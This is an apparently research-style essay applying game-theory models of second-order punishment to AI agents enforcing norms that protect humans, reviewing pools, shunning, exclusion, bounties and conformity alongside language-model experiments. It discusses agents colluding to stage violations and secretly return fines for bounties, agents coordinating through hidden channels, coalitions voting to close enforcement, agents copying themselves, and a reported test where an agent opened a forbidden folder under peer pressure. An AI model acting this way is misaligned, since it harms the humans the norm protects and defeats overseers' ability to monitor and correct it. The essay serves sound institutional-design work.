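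The players in that experiment could not choose whether non-payers could be fined. In *Democratic Decisions Establish Stable Authorities That Overcome the Paradox of Second-Order Punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2014) let people choose between a community that fined those who didn't pay for punishment and one that didn't. Players tended to prefer the community without these fines when they could move at any time, but preferred the one with them when they had to vote once and accept the majority's decision for the whole game.

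A vote like that makes sense for people who benefit from each other's cooperation. In the ordinary version of the ten-agent example, agents end at −0.5 each if they all pay into a pool and −2.4 each if they all violate, so they should vote for the pool. When the harm falls on humans instead, the agents still end at −0.5 each with the pool, but they end at 3 each if they all violate. Second-order fines could still keep any one agent paying, but selfish agents wouldn't vote to introduce them.

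### What a pool can afford

If too few agents pay, a pool can run out of money. Perc simulated this on a grid where each player plays public goods games with its four neighbours and tends to copy neighbours that earn more. Payers give the pool a fee, violators pay a full fine, and compliers pay a fraction δ of it. Perc assumes that a fine costs the pool as much as it takes from the offender, so the pool's balance is

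fee × share of payers − fine × (δ × share of compliers + share of violators).

Payers do better than compliers when

δ × fine > fee.

If the fee is 1 and compliers pay half the full fine, the critical fine is 2. In one pair of simulations, compliers eliminated payers at a fine of 1.99, and payers eliminated compliers at 2.01. The pool covered its costs only where compliers had died out. Under favourable conditions, it could cover them even when violators made up half the population. Perc concluded from this that second-order free riders threaten the institution more than violators do.

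The result is so sharp because every offender in Perc's model faces the full fine, however few players pay into the pool. Even a few payers therefore have a complete institution behind them. In the ten-agent example, by contrast, fines grow with the number of payers, so a lone payer among nine violators would end at −0.5 while each violator would still keep 2.5. Perc's model is therefore better evidence that a working pool can keep its payers than that a few payers could start one.

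Perc's players also get a return on what they contribute to the shared project, but agents enforcing a norm that protects humans wouldn't. With the return set to zero in Perc's payoff formulas and the fee kept at 1, payers do better than violators only when the fine exceeds 6. The pool could then cover its costs only if violators made up less than about a seventh of the population. A pool that protects humans would probably need outside money to deal with a large rise in violations.

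An institution might instead keep the fines it collects. With eight payers and two violators in the group of ten, the fees bring in 4 and the fines 8, so the pool could refund the fees and still have money left. But this income would disappear when violations stopped, and until then the institution would have a reason to want more violations.

### Freedom to stay out

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, neither form of punishment emerges unless players are free to stay out. The idea comes from Hauert and colleagues' *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007). *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Free riders first displace cooperators, and the shared project collapses. Players who stay out for a small income then earn more than the remaining free riders and replace them. Once most players stay out,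 a few who join and cooperate earn more still, so cooperation starts again. Whether the new cooperators are mostly compliers or enforcers depends on chance. If enforcers become common, free riders find it much harder to return.

Hauert and colleagues assumed that players who stay out have no effect on the others. Song and colleagues let each player who stays out increase or reduce the project's proceeds. The next table gives the share of time that enforcers dominate the population when contributions triple in value.

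| Effect of each non-participant on the project | Staying out pays 0.5 | Staying out pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes away 1 | Enforcers prevail | 13% |
| None | 86% | 86% |
| Adds 1 | None; free riders take over | 88% |

In the lower left result, help from outsiders destroys enforcement because free riders inside the project share in that help. The free riders then get higher payoffs than the outsiders, so outsiders no longer replace them and the cycle stops. When outsiders do damage and staying out has a high payoff, joining becomes unattractive and most players remain outside.

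Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 random combinations of settings. Enforcers were almost absent in the vast majority of cases where staying out carried a penalty. A developer who relied on this cycle would therefore have to make leaving fairly attractive, which would be risky if agents outside the group could still harm humans. Damage by outsiders lowers participants' income in the model, but harm to humans wouldn't lower the agents' income.

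The cycle would also have trouble starting, because it depends on free riders earning little when everyone free-rides, and ten agents that all harm humans earn 3 each. Agents that stay out would have to earn more than 3 to replace the free riders, and pool members would have to earn even more after paying the fee. Unless somebody supplied that income, the freedom to leave would mainly help agents avoid fines. Humans would probably have to make membership compulsory, or tie it to something agents can't do without, such as computing power.

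Population size is another obstacle. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that in earlier models punishment pools rarely emerge in very large populations, even when participation is optional. In their own model, a matching fund that rewards cooperators can turn a population of free riders into one of pool punishers, especially if it also rewards those who contribute to the punishment pool. The reward fund eventually disappears. A developer could skip the reward fund by starting with only agents that contribute to the pool, but might need one if the pool later collapsed.

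### Do language models join groups that punish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents played 15 rounds. Each round, an agent chose a group and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and split it equally among the members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

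| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
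| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |

The first four are traditional models, and the next five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The traditional models contributed more, and three of the four almost always chose the sanctioning group. o1-mini chose it least often, and its stated reason was that without sanctions it could earn the most by contributing nothing. But o3-mini at medium effort, also a reasoning model, chose the sanctioning group every time. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs.

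An agent can join an institution without enforcing its rules. GPT-4o nearly always joined but never punished anyone, while people in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The traditional models had few serious free riders to punish, since none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or less. The results are therefore little evidence of whether these models would pay to stop a determined violator.

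The sanctioning group also wasn't strictly a pool, because members decided individually how to spend their tokens after seeing the contributions. The agents themselves benefited from the project. Llama, for instance, justified contributing partly by what the project would earn it, a reason that wouldn't apply to protecting humans. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the experiment in early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

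### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents can also design an institution instead of choosing a ready-made one. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b started without any rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group adopted those that won a majority. The simulation also removed the worst-performing agent every ten turns. The experiment had ten runs in each of three settings: a grid where agents gathered resources, a public goods game and a trading market.

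No agent in the 30 runs proposed costly peer punishment, a rule that agents should give up something of their own to punish others. This is less surprising because only the public goods game had an action designed for punishing. Agents on the grid could attack or steal, and the traders could do neither.

In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted administrative penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for members that contributed too little. These rules resemble pool punishment, but the agents neither funded enforcement nor assigned anyone to carry it out, so the second-order problem remained unsolved. They wrote as if the simulation would deduct the penalties automatically, but it didn't.

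Niranjani and colleagues compared these rules with ones that an automated search had found by testing many candidates. For the public goods game, the search produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish a player that contributed less, and announce the intention to contribute. Groups with the search's rules averaged 0.47 on a score that combined wealth and survival and subtracted for conflict, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.34 for groups with none.

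Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to punishment, but in their public goods game, agents spent no tokens on punishing in any run. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the instruction to contribute everything could explain the whole gain.

A further test is more informative about norms that protect outsiders. The experimenters lowered the return on the project so that each contributed token produced only 0.75 tokens for the group. Contributing now made the agents poorer, as keeping a human-protecting norm does. Groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.54, groups without rules 0.51, and groups that had to keep contributing 0.48. Niranjani and colleagues consider it an advantage that self-written rules adapt to incentives. If the contributions had protected humans, the same flexibility would have been dangerous, because agents would have had a reason to write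 rules that let them stop contributing.

### Who pays for the pool, and who runs it

Huang, Truong and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, that researchers should evaluate agents together with the institutions they work in. Agents that are safe individually can still exhaust a shared resource or punish each other in escalating cascades. Huang and colleagues concentrate on sanctions because rules have no consequences without them, but they also want institutions to make sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. They propose testing different enforcement systems across models, tasks and mixtures of agents.

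They are mainly concerned with resources that agents share. An institution could manage those well and still let its members harm outsiders, so tests of a norm that protects humans would have to measure harm to humans separately. The tests would also have to compare agent-run institutions with human-run ones, which neither Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nor Niranjani and colleagues did.

If agents both fund and run the pool, second-order fines stop any one of them from leaving, but not a large enough group leaving together. Suppose all ten agents pay, and then four stop paying and start violating in the same round. The six remaining payers can fine each violator only 3, so each violator ends up with 0, which is better than the −0.5 it had as a payer. If only three defected, each would be fined 3.5 and would gain nothing by leaving. A majority could also vote to close the pool, since the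 agents would be richer if they all harmed humans.

An agent-run pool therefore needs some rules that the agents can't repeal. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules about who holds authority and rules for everyday operations. Törnberg argues that humans must keep authority over an institution's purposes and limits, while agents decide how to carry out their tasks. In a pool, humans could decide what counts as a violation and require fines for non-payment, and agents could collect the fees and look for violators.

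Takeover is a bigger danger with pool punishment than with peer punishment because a pool concentrates the power to punish. A corrupt peer enforcer can take 1 from a target, whereas whoever controls a pool with nine contributors can take 4.5. Törnberg suggests that agents should hold authority only as long as they perform well, that institutions should record their decisions, and that independent reviewers should hear appeals. Performance measures can encourage conformity, though, and reviewers may share the original judge's biases, especially if they run on the same model.

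The payers could also control the enforcer through its budget. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) tested groups of people in which one leader could punish any member, using only money that the members chose to provide. Members can stop funding a leader who abuses the position, but they can also stop to save money or because the leader is too strict with violators. Agents that gained from harming humans would prefer a leader who ignored the harm.

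Humans have a much stronger reason to keep the pool going. In the ten-agent example, the ten fees total 5 a round, while general violation costs humans 54 and paying the agents not to violate would cost at least 30. If humans paid the 5 themselves, a lone violator would end at −2 and every other agent at 0. No agent would give up anything for enforcement, so compliers would have no advantage over anyone. If companies copied their most profitable agents, that wouldn't replace the human inspectors.

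The free-rider problem would then return among humans. Each company or government would benefit from inspections that others paid for, and all might cut the budget after some years without a visible violation. Compulsory fees would be more reliable than donations. Humans could require the companies that operate the agents to pay these fees as a condition of using computing power or selling services. A company that profited from violations would still have a reason to lobby for weak fines, so the inspectors would need some independence from the companies that fund them.

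Operators are also easier to hold responsible than agents. Törnberg points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which makes it harder to enforce obligations and sanctions against them. A fined agent might disappear, and a new copy might start work without owing the fine. Törnberg would hold identifiable people or organisations accountable, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* similarly calls for standard agent IDs, registries of models and continuous monitoring. Without such measures, the people running a pool couldn't tell who had paid, let alone who had harmed someone.

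Humans would still have to understand what the agents were doing. *Institutional AI* (2026) imposes explicit, enforceable external rules on language-model agents that compete as sellers and might collude. Collusion normally hurts customers rather than sellers, so this case is close to enforcing norms that protect humans. But agents can also coordinate through hidden channels, as the paper notes, and people are slower than software. A human-run institution would probably have to leave much of the monitoring to other agents and pay them enough that reporting a violation didn't leave them worse off than ignoring it.

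## Sanctions that cost little or repay the enforcer

Enforcers could also reduce or reverse their disadvantage by using sanctions that burden them less, or that leave them better off than doing nothing. Theorists have proposed several such sanctions, but some work only because the agents themselves benefit from the norm.

### Punishing only in numbers

An enforcer acting alone among violators loses a lot and has little effect. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models enforcers that first find out how many others are willing to punish. Groups in the model have 18 members and last 25 rounds on average. At the start, each enforcer gives up some of its payoff to signal its willingness. If at least τ other members signal too, the enforcers keep the norm and jointly punish anyone who breaks it. If fewer do, they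 punish nobody and break the norm themselves, so each loses only what it gave up to signal. That amount has to be large enough that agents don't gain by signalling and then leaving the punishing to others.

Punishing also becomes cheaper as more enforcers join in. When m enforcers punish a violator together, each pays

k ÷ mᵃ,

where k is what a lone punisher would pay. With a = 2, the value Boyd and colleagues use, four enforcers pay a sixteenth of k each and a quarter of k between them. The reasoning is that a heavily outnumbered violator can hardly hurt anyone in return.

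In a group with exactly τ + 1 enforcers, punishment stops if any of them quits, so none can leave the work to the rest. Suppose that in the ordinary version of the ten-agent example, where violations harm the agents, it takes four enforcers to start punishing and the group has exactly four. If one quits, everybody violates, and the quitter ends at −2.4 instead of roughly 0. In a group with five or more, an enforcer still does better by quitting. Enforcers and compliers therefore end up coexisting, in proportions where enforcers' gains in groups at the threshold offset their losses in other groups.

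Enforcers can spread even when they start out very rare, if they meet each other slightly more often than they would by chance. Boyd and colleagues set this tendency at 0.07, a rough estimate of how closely related the members of human foraging groups are. On average, a rare enforcer then has about 1.2 other enforcers among its 17 companions, and some groups reach the threshold. If cooperators produce four times what they give up, enforcers spread for thresholds up to τ = 3, or four enforcers in a group of 18. They can't spread from such a rare start if cooperators produce only twice what they give up.

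None of this helps enforcers when the victims are human. An enforcer that quits a group at the threshold then gets a payoff of 3 instead of 0, because everyone is free to violate and the harm falls on humans. So enforcers lose their advantage in the only groups where they had one. Meeting each other more often wouldn't help either, since they would have no benefit to share.

The lower cost does remain. Suppose the enforcers in the ten-agent example jointly fine a violator 4, and each loses 4 ÷ m², where m is the number of enforcers. With eight enforcers, one complier and one violator, each enforcer loses 0.0625 instead of 1. With the usual base amount of 10, the number of enforcers per complier falls from 8 to 7.95 in the next round, rather than to 7.2. Compliers still gain on enforcers, but about sixteen times more slowly, and a small reward for enforcers or a light fine on compliers would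 be enough to stop them. This depends on agents being able to share the work easily. If each had to investigate the violation for itself, eight enforcers would together do eight times as much work as one.

### Heavier fines where most agents comply

Enforcers can also adjust their fines to the agents around them. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, simulate players on a grid, in overlapping groups of five, who tend to copy neighbours that earn more. One type of enforcer always imposes the same fine. The other doubles both the fine and its own cost in groups where at least half the members contribute.

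Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments that people punished defection more when most of their partners cooperated than when most defected (*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*).

In the simulations, contributions multiply by 2.5 and a basic fine costs the enforcer 0.4. Violators no longer dominate the population once the basic fine reaches about 0.46. When Lee and colleagues reversed the rule, so that enforcers doubled the fine in groups where most members violated, the basic fine had to reach 0.54. Enforcers following the reversed rule spent heavily where they were outnumbered and died out. The abstract describes the difference of about 15% as a saving over uniform enforcement, but it compares the two context-dependent rules, and both simulations also contained uniform enforcers.

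The rule doesn't reduce an enforcer's disadvantage against compliers in its own group. Where most members contribute, an enforcer that doubles its fines falls twice as far behind a complier as one that doesn't. Enforcers that double their fines survive because heavy fines at the edge of a cooperative area help that area expand, and cooperative areas are richer. In a group of five contributors, each member earns 1.5, while members of a group of five violators earn nothing. If the contributions went to humans, each contributor would end at −1 and each violator would still be at 0, so cooperative areas would no longer be richer. Lee and colleagues tested only returns of 2.5 and 4, so their simulations don't show whether the rule would work in that case.

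### Refusing to help violators

Some sanctions save the enforcer resources. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) study agents that punish by withholding help. Each agent first decides whether to contribute to a common project. The group then plays a series of rounds. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give it. These rounds model indirect reciprocity, in which agents help someone who may never help them back because helping keeps them in good standing with everyone else.

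The enforcers in this model, called shunners, help only agents in good standing. An agent that didn't contribute to the project is in bad standing for life. An agent that fails to help another in good standing loses its own good standing until it next helps someone in need. Refusing to help an agent in bad standing doesn't damage the refuser's reputation.

We can apply this to the group of ten by replacing the common project with a single chance to gain 3 by harming humans. Suppose there are eight shunners, one complier that helps everybody, and one violator that helps nobody. Each agent needs help once, and when it is helped, it gains 2 and the giver loses 1.

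| Type of agent | Gain from violation | Help received | Cost of help given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunner | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Complier | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Violator | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The complier's payoff is 1 lower than the shunners' because it helped the violator. With the base amount of 10, the number of shunners per complier rises from 8 to about 8.5. When one side refuses to trade, as in Chassang's model, both sides lose a profitable exchange, but a shunner loses nothing by withholding help.

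Shunners keep a small advantage over compliers even when nobody violates the norm, because agents in the model sometimes fail to help by mistake and temporarily lose their good standing. Unlike compliers, shunners save money by refusing to help these agents. This advantage prevents the drift that weakens peer punishment.

A few violators can't invade a population of shunners if

((n − 1) ÷ n) × ((1 − e) ÷ (1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > g.

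Here n is the size of the group, b is the value of help, c is what the giver loses by helping, e is the probability of a mistake, w is the probability that another round follows, and g is what an agent gives up by keeping the norm. With ten agents, the same values of help, ten rounds on average and 5% mistakes, the left side is about 8.2, well above the 3 an agent would gain from a violation.

This condition does not depend on the benefit that the norm produces. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that shunning can therefore sustain even norms that do a group more harm than good. A norm that protects only humans burdens the agents without benefiting them, so of the remedies that repay the enforcer, shunning carries over best to AI agents. But the gain from breaking the norm must stay small compared with the value of help. If an agent could gain 3 in every round instead of once, help would have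 to be worth about 3.7 more than the helper gives up, instead of 1 more.

The model also depends on shared reputations, since every member knows everyone's history and all agree on who is in good standing. Panchanathan and Boyd left out errors of perception because including them made the mathematics intractable. Suppose an honest enforcer refuses to help a violator, but a second agent missed the violation. The second agent still considers the violator in good standing, so it counts the refusal against the enforcer and stops helping it. A shared register of violations would help, but somebody has to keep it accurate, and agents that relied on it without helping to maintain it would again be second-order free riders.

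Fowler (2005) objects in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* that the model omits agents that contribute to the project but never help anyone. Using a simplified version of the model, Fowler argues that cooperation breaks down once such agents appear. Under the original rules, shunners would stop helping such an agent as soon as it refused to help somebody in good standing, so the objection seems strongest where refusals are hard to observe. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply.

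Shunners also have trouble getting started among agents that already help each other but don't care about the norm. Such agents, called reciprocators, stop helping a shunner when they see it refuse to help partners they consider respectable. Suppose reciprocators in the group of ten each gain 3 by harming humans, and the two types have stopped helping each other. If each agent needs help once, two shunners earn 1 each and eight reciprocators earn 10 each. Shunners earn more than reciprocators only when there are at least seven shunners. In the original model, selection tends to favour shunners over reciprocators when the group gains more from the norm than it gives up, but a norm that benefits only humans doesn't meet that condition. A developer would do better to build the norm into the agents' reputations from the start than to add it after they had begun helping each other without it.

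People don't seem to make this connection readily. In experiments by Krasnow and colleagues, participants who punished a partner for cheating them were much more likely to cooperate with that partner later, and paid no attention to how the partner had treated third parties. Agents that learned from such behaviour might keep helping a partner that was reliable towards them but defrauded humans.

### Excluding violators from shared gains

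When the authorities suspend a reckless driver's licence, the other drivers have slightly emptier roads. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) models sanctions that benefit those who remain. Each contributor pays c into a common project, which multiplies the total by r and divides it among the group's n members. An excluder contributes and also pays γ for each violator it shuts out. The violator receives nothing, and the others divide its share.

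A lone excluder among violators shuts out all n − 1 of them and keeps everything its own contribution produces. It does better than they do if

γ < (r − 1)c ÷ (n − 1).

In a group of five where contributions of 1 triple in value, the limit is 0.5 per violator. Excluders can therefore spread from a single agent, which ordinary punishers can't do in this game.

Compliers still do better than excluders in the same group, since they receive the larger share without bearing the cost of exclusion. But excluders are always in groups where someone excludes violators, while compliers often aren't. The next table compares two groups of five, each with one violator and an exclusion cost of 0.1.

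| Type of agent | Group with one excluder and three compliers | Group with four compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Excluder | 1.9 | – |
| Complier | 2 | 1.4 |
| Violator | 0 | 2.4 |

The seven compliers average about 1.66, less than the excluder's 1.9. With these numbers, Sasaki and Uchida's formulas imply that excluders do better than compliers until excluders make up about 45% of the population, and that violating is no longer advantageous once excluders exceed about 4.5%. As long as a few violators keep appearing, the share of excluders stays near 45% and the norm holds.

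Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017) report in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* that exclusion always outperforms fines when individuals impose the sanction, and that it also outperforms them when a pool does.

Excluders gain their advantage by dividing what the norm produces, but a norm that only stops agents from harming humans produces nothing for the agents to divide. In Sasaki and Uchida's condition, r is then zero and the limit on γ is negative, so an excluder would lose even if exclusion were free.

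Agents could instead exclude violators from something else they share. Suppose the ten agents divide computing time worth 40 a round, or 4 each. A violator that keeps its share ends the round with 7. If the others exclude it, it ends with 3, and each of the other nine receives 4.44. Each of the nine gains as long as it gives up less than 0.44 to exclude the violator, even though no agent benefits from the norm itself.

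This works only if the violator adds nothing to what the agents share. Sasaki and Uchida's violators contribute nothing, so removing them doesn't reduce the total. But an agent that defrauds humans may still do productive work with other agents. If each of the ten had produced 4 of the 40, removing one would leave 36 for nine agents, and nobody would gain. Where the total is fixed, expelling an innocent agent frees just as much computing time as expelling a guilty one.

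Excluders also need to spot violators with little effort. Sasaki and Uchida find that if monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, compliers outperform them and full cooperation is no longer stable. Agents could easily notice a missing contribution to their own project, but they may have to search for harm done to people outside it. But Sasaki and Uchida also cite an experiment in which exclusion worked among people even when it reduced the excluders' short-term earnings, so excluders may not always need a direct gain.

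### Rewards for enforcing

Punishing can also signal that the punisher is trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, found that people placed more trust in those who had punished selfishness towards others, and that these punishers did behave more reliably. An enforcer might recover its losses by attracting better partners. But Mathew (2017) notes that people see punishers as aggressive and like them less than second-order free riders. AI agents would have little reason to value the signal unless agents that protected humans also tended to treat other agents well, although humans choosing which agents to hire might value it.

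Humans could also pay enforcers directly. Suppose an enforcer receives a bounty of B for each violator it fines. In the original ten-agent example, an enforcer facing x violators then earns (B − 1)x and a complier earns 0, so B must be at least 1 for enforcers to earn as much as compliers. At exactly 1 the two types earn the same and their shares drift, so humans would have to pay slightly more. With eight enforcers and one violator, a bounty of 1 costs humans 8. If the enforcers shared the work as in the earlier example, 0.0625 each would be enough, or 0.5 in total.

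Any bounty that puts enforcers ahead of compliers also makes false accusations profitable, unless humans check them. With a bounty of 1.2, an enforcer that fines an innocent agent gives up 1, collects 1.2 and keeps 0.2. If humans recognise a false accusation with probability d and then refuse to pay, lying is unprofitable when

(1 − d) × B < 1.

They would have to catch more than a sixth of false accusations with a bounty of 1.2, and more than half with a bounty of 2. Penalties for false accusers would lower these figures, but might also discourage honest agents from reporting violations they couldn't prove.

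Agents could also stage real violations and share the reward. Suppose one agent harms humans and four enforcers fine it, with a bounty of 1.5. The violator gains 3, pays 4 in fines and ends at −1. Each enforcer ends 0.5 ahead, so they have 2 between them and could pay the violator 1.5 to go through with it. Humans would lose 5.4 from the violation and another 6 in bounties. For these five agents, staging a violation pays whenever

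3 − 4 − 4 + 4B > 0,

which means a bounty above 1.25. A bounty between 1 and 1.25 would keep enforcers ahead without making the scheme worthwhile. But if the enforcers collected the fines and secretly handed them back, any bounty above 0.25 would be enough, and humans could no longer find an amount that was both sufficient and safe. They would have to make sure that fines really left the violator poorer.

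Preferred treatment, such as cheaper computing or first choice of work, gives agents no reason to stage violations, because an enforcer receives it whether or not anyone violates. If an enforcer loses 1 by punishing a violator and one violation occurs every ten rounds, it loses 0.1 a round on average, so privileges worth 0.2 a round would leave it 0.1 ahead. They would also keep enforcers ahead of compliers in periods without violations, when bounties pay nothing. But a complier can pose as an enforcer until a violation happens, then avoid the loss of 1 by not punishing the violator. If humans always noticed and withdrew the privileges, the agent would give up the net gain of 0.1 in every later round, so punishing would be the better choice only if it expected to work for more than ten further rounds.

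An agent can also collect bounties while violating the norm itself. D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues (2013), in *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation*, study a game in which "informants" harm others but also punish others who do so. In their laboratory experiments, informants were even more important for reaching and sustaining cooperation than the theory predicted. If nearly every agent violated the norm, humans might therefore have to pay some violators to punish others. Once enough agents kept the norm, humans could restrict bounties to those with a clean record and stop paying agents that harmed them.

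## How AI agents are copied and retrained

The remedies described so far change what enforcers earn relative to compliers, on the assumption that types that earn more become more common. For AI agents, whether that happens depends on who copies them and why.

### What counts as reproduction

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet all three. Later agents can resemble earlier ones without being exact copies, because a developer can modify an old model or an agent can imitate another. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors if the developer reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked well.

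A willingness to punish violators could spread or disappear in several ways. The most familiar is that companies and users keep the agents that earn the most. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that developers already base new models on their most successful ones, and that rivals imitate them. An enforcer that turns down a profitable deal with a violator, or uses computing time to report one, earns less for its operator than a complier. A manager who compares only revenue will therefore tend to replace enforcers with compliers, even if the manager has nothing against enforcement.

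Agents can also copy successful peers directly. If they copy a peer's whole set of instructions, they also copy whether it punishes violations. Enforcement could then spread by luck, because if skill changes earnings by 20% and enforcement lowers them by only 1%, the top earner may well be an enforcer. Agents that comply but don't punish would still become more common on average. This would happen faster if agents could choose which instructions to copy, because those seeking higher earnings would leave out the punishing.

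Retraining can turn enforcers into compliers without replacing any agents. If a developer rewards only completed tasks, an agent that spends time or money on punishing gets a lower score and learns to stop. This happens even if no company compares enforcers with compliers. A developer can prevent it by also rewarding enforcement.

Finally, agents could launch copies of themselves and pay for the computing power out of their earnings, much as Chassang's farms expand. Enforcers could afford fewer copies than compliers. This route could also be very fast. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the time elapsed, and that several generations of AI agents could fit into a few minutes.

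### When an operator would switch enforcement off

An operator can end enforcement without waiting for selection. Suppose a company runs four of the enforcers in the group of ten. Each loses 1 per violation and spends another 0.05 a round on watching for violations. With one violation every ten rounds, the company would save 4 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.6 a round by switching enforcement off. In general, it comes out ahead by switching off when

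M × (k × v + w) > L.

Here M is the number of enforcers the company runs, k is what each enforcer loses per violation, v is the number of violations per round, w is what each enforcer spends on watching, and L is what the company expects to lose per round from switching off.

In the ordinary version of the problem, L includes harm to the company's own agents. Each extra violation takes 0.6 from each of the four agents, or 2.4 in total, so one extra violation every four rounds would cancel the saving. When humans bear the harm, L is zero unless somebody holds the company responsible. If a regulator had a 1% chance of noticing each round, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to outweigh the saving.

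The saving is largest when violations are frequent, rising to 4.2 with one violation per round, so the company has the most reason to stop enforcing when humans most need it to continue. The company may also stop during periods without violations, because it still pays 0.2 a round for watching and sees nothing in return. Hendrycks expects human oversight of AI to fade in a similar way, as people check carefully at first, then check less for efficiency after months or years without a correction.

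### Copying the majority

People don't only copy those who earn more. They also tend to copy what most others do, and Henrich and Boyd showed that even a weak tendency of this kind can keep punishment going. Write p for the share of agents that punish, D for what they earn minus what non-punishers earn, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a for the strength of the pull towards the majority. In each round, their model gives

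change in p = p(1 − p) × [(1 − a) × D + a × (2p − 1)].

The last term is positive whenever more than half the agents punish. If nobody violates the norm, D is zero and only this term is left, so it counteracts the drift that would otherwise gradually reduce enforcement.

Conformity alone could sustain a norm without any punishment only if a were above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider that very unlikely, because no useful new practice could then spread. Sustaining punishment takes much less. If agents break the norm only by mistake, punishers rarely have to act, and a must exceed roughly

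rate of mistakes × (cost of fining ÷ fine).

If agents make mistakes 1% of the time and a fine takes twice what it costs the punisher, the threshold is about 0.5%. Each added level of punishment for non-punishers multiplies the threshold by the group size times the mistake rate, so in a group of ten the next threshold is about 0.05%. As long as this product is below one, adding enough levels makes even a very weak pull strong enough. In a group of 1,000, that requires fewer than one action in a thousand to be a mistake.

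Conformity can make up for fines that are too low. If fines take back only 80% of the gain from a violation, a conformity pull of more than one sixth still maintains the norm.

As with moralists and shunners, the norm's benefit doesn't affect any of these thresholds, so conformist copying works equally well when only humans benefit.

It works less well against deliberate violators, whose violations aren't limited to rare mistakes. In the earlier group of eight enforcers, one complier and one violator, if payoffs are scaled so that fining nine violators counts as a loss of 1, fining one is a loss of 1/9. Eight of the nine agents that keep the norm punish, so 2p − 1 is 7/9 and a must exceed 1/8, which is 25 times the threshold for occasional mistakes.

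Conformity also stabilizes whatever behavior is common, including widespread violation of the norm, which is the other stable state in Henrich and Boyd's model. If enforcers lost their majority, conformity would make that majority harder to regain.

There is some evidence that AI agents conform. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports one such finding. It also covers follow-up work, not yet peer-reviewed, that adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a clearly wrong majority. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. The agent could read messages from ten teammates, who first agreed to obey. It opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammates changed position,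 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

Four out of ten is a minority, so this isn't the majority-copying that Henrich and Boyd describe. Violations may spread from agent to agent even without a majority, which would be worse for the norm. The test is weak evidence either way. Check Point sells protection for AI agents, and its staff wrote all the teammates' messages. They also adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. The agent could not punish anyone.

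### Learning from successful peers

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let language-model agents punish and learn from each other. They presented the study at AAMAS 2026, a conference on systems of interacting agents. The agents fished from a shared stock that grew back between rounds, slowly in a harsh environment and faster in a rich one. In each round, they decided how hard to fish and could give up something to punish another agent. They also saw how some of their peers were doing and voted on a group rule. Nobody told them how their actions would affect their payoffs. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

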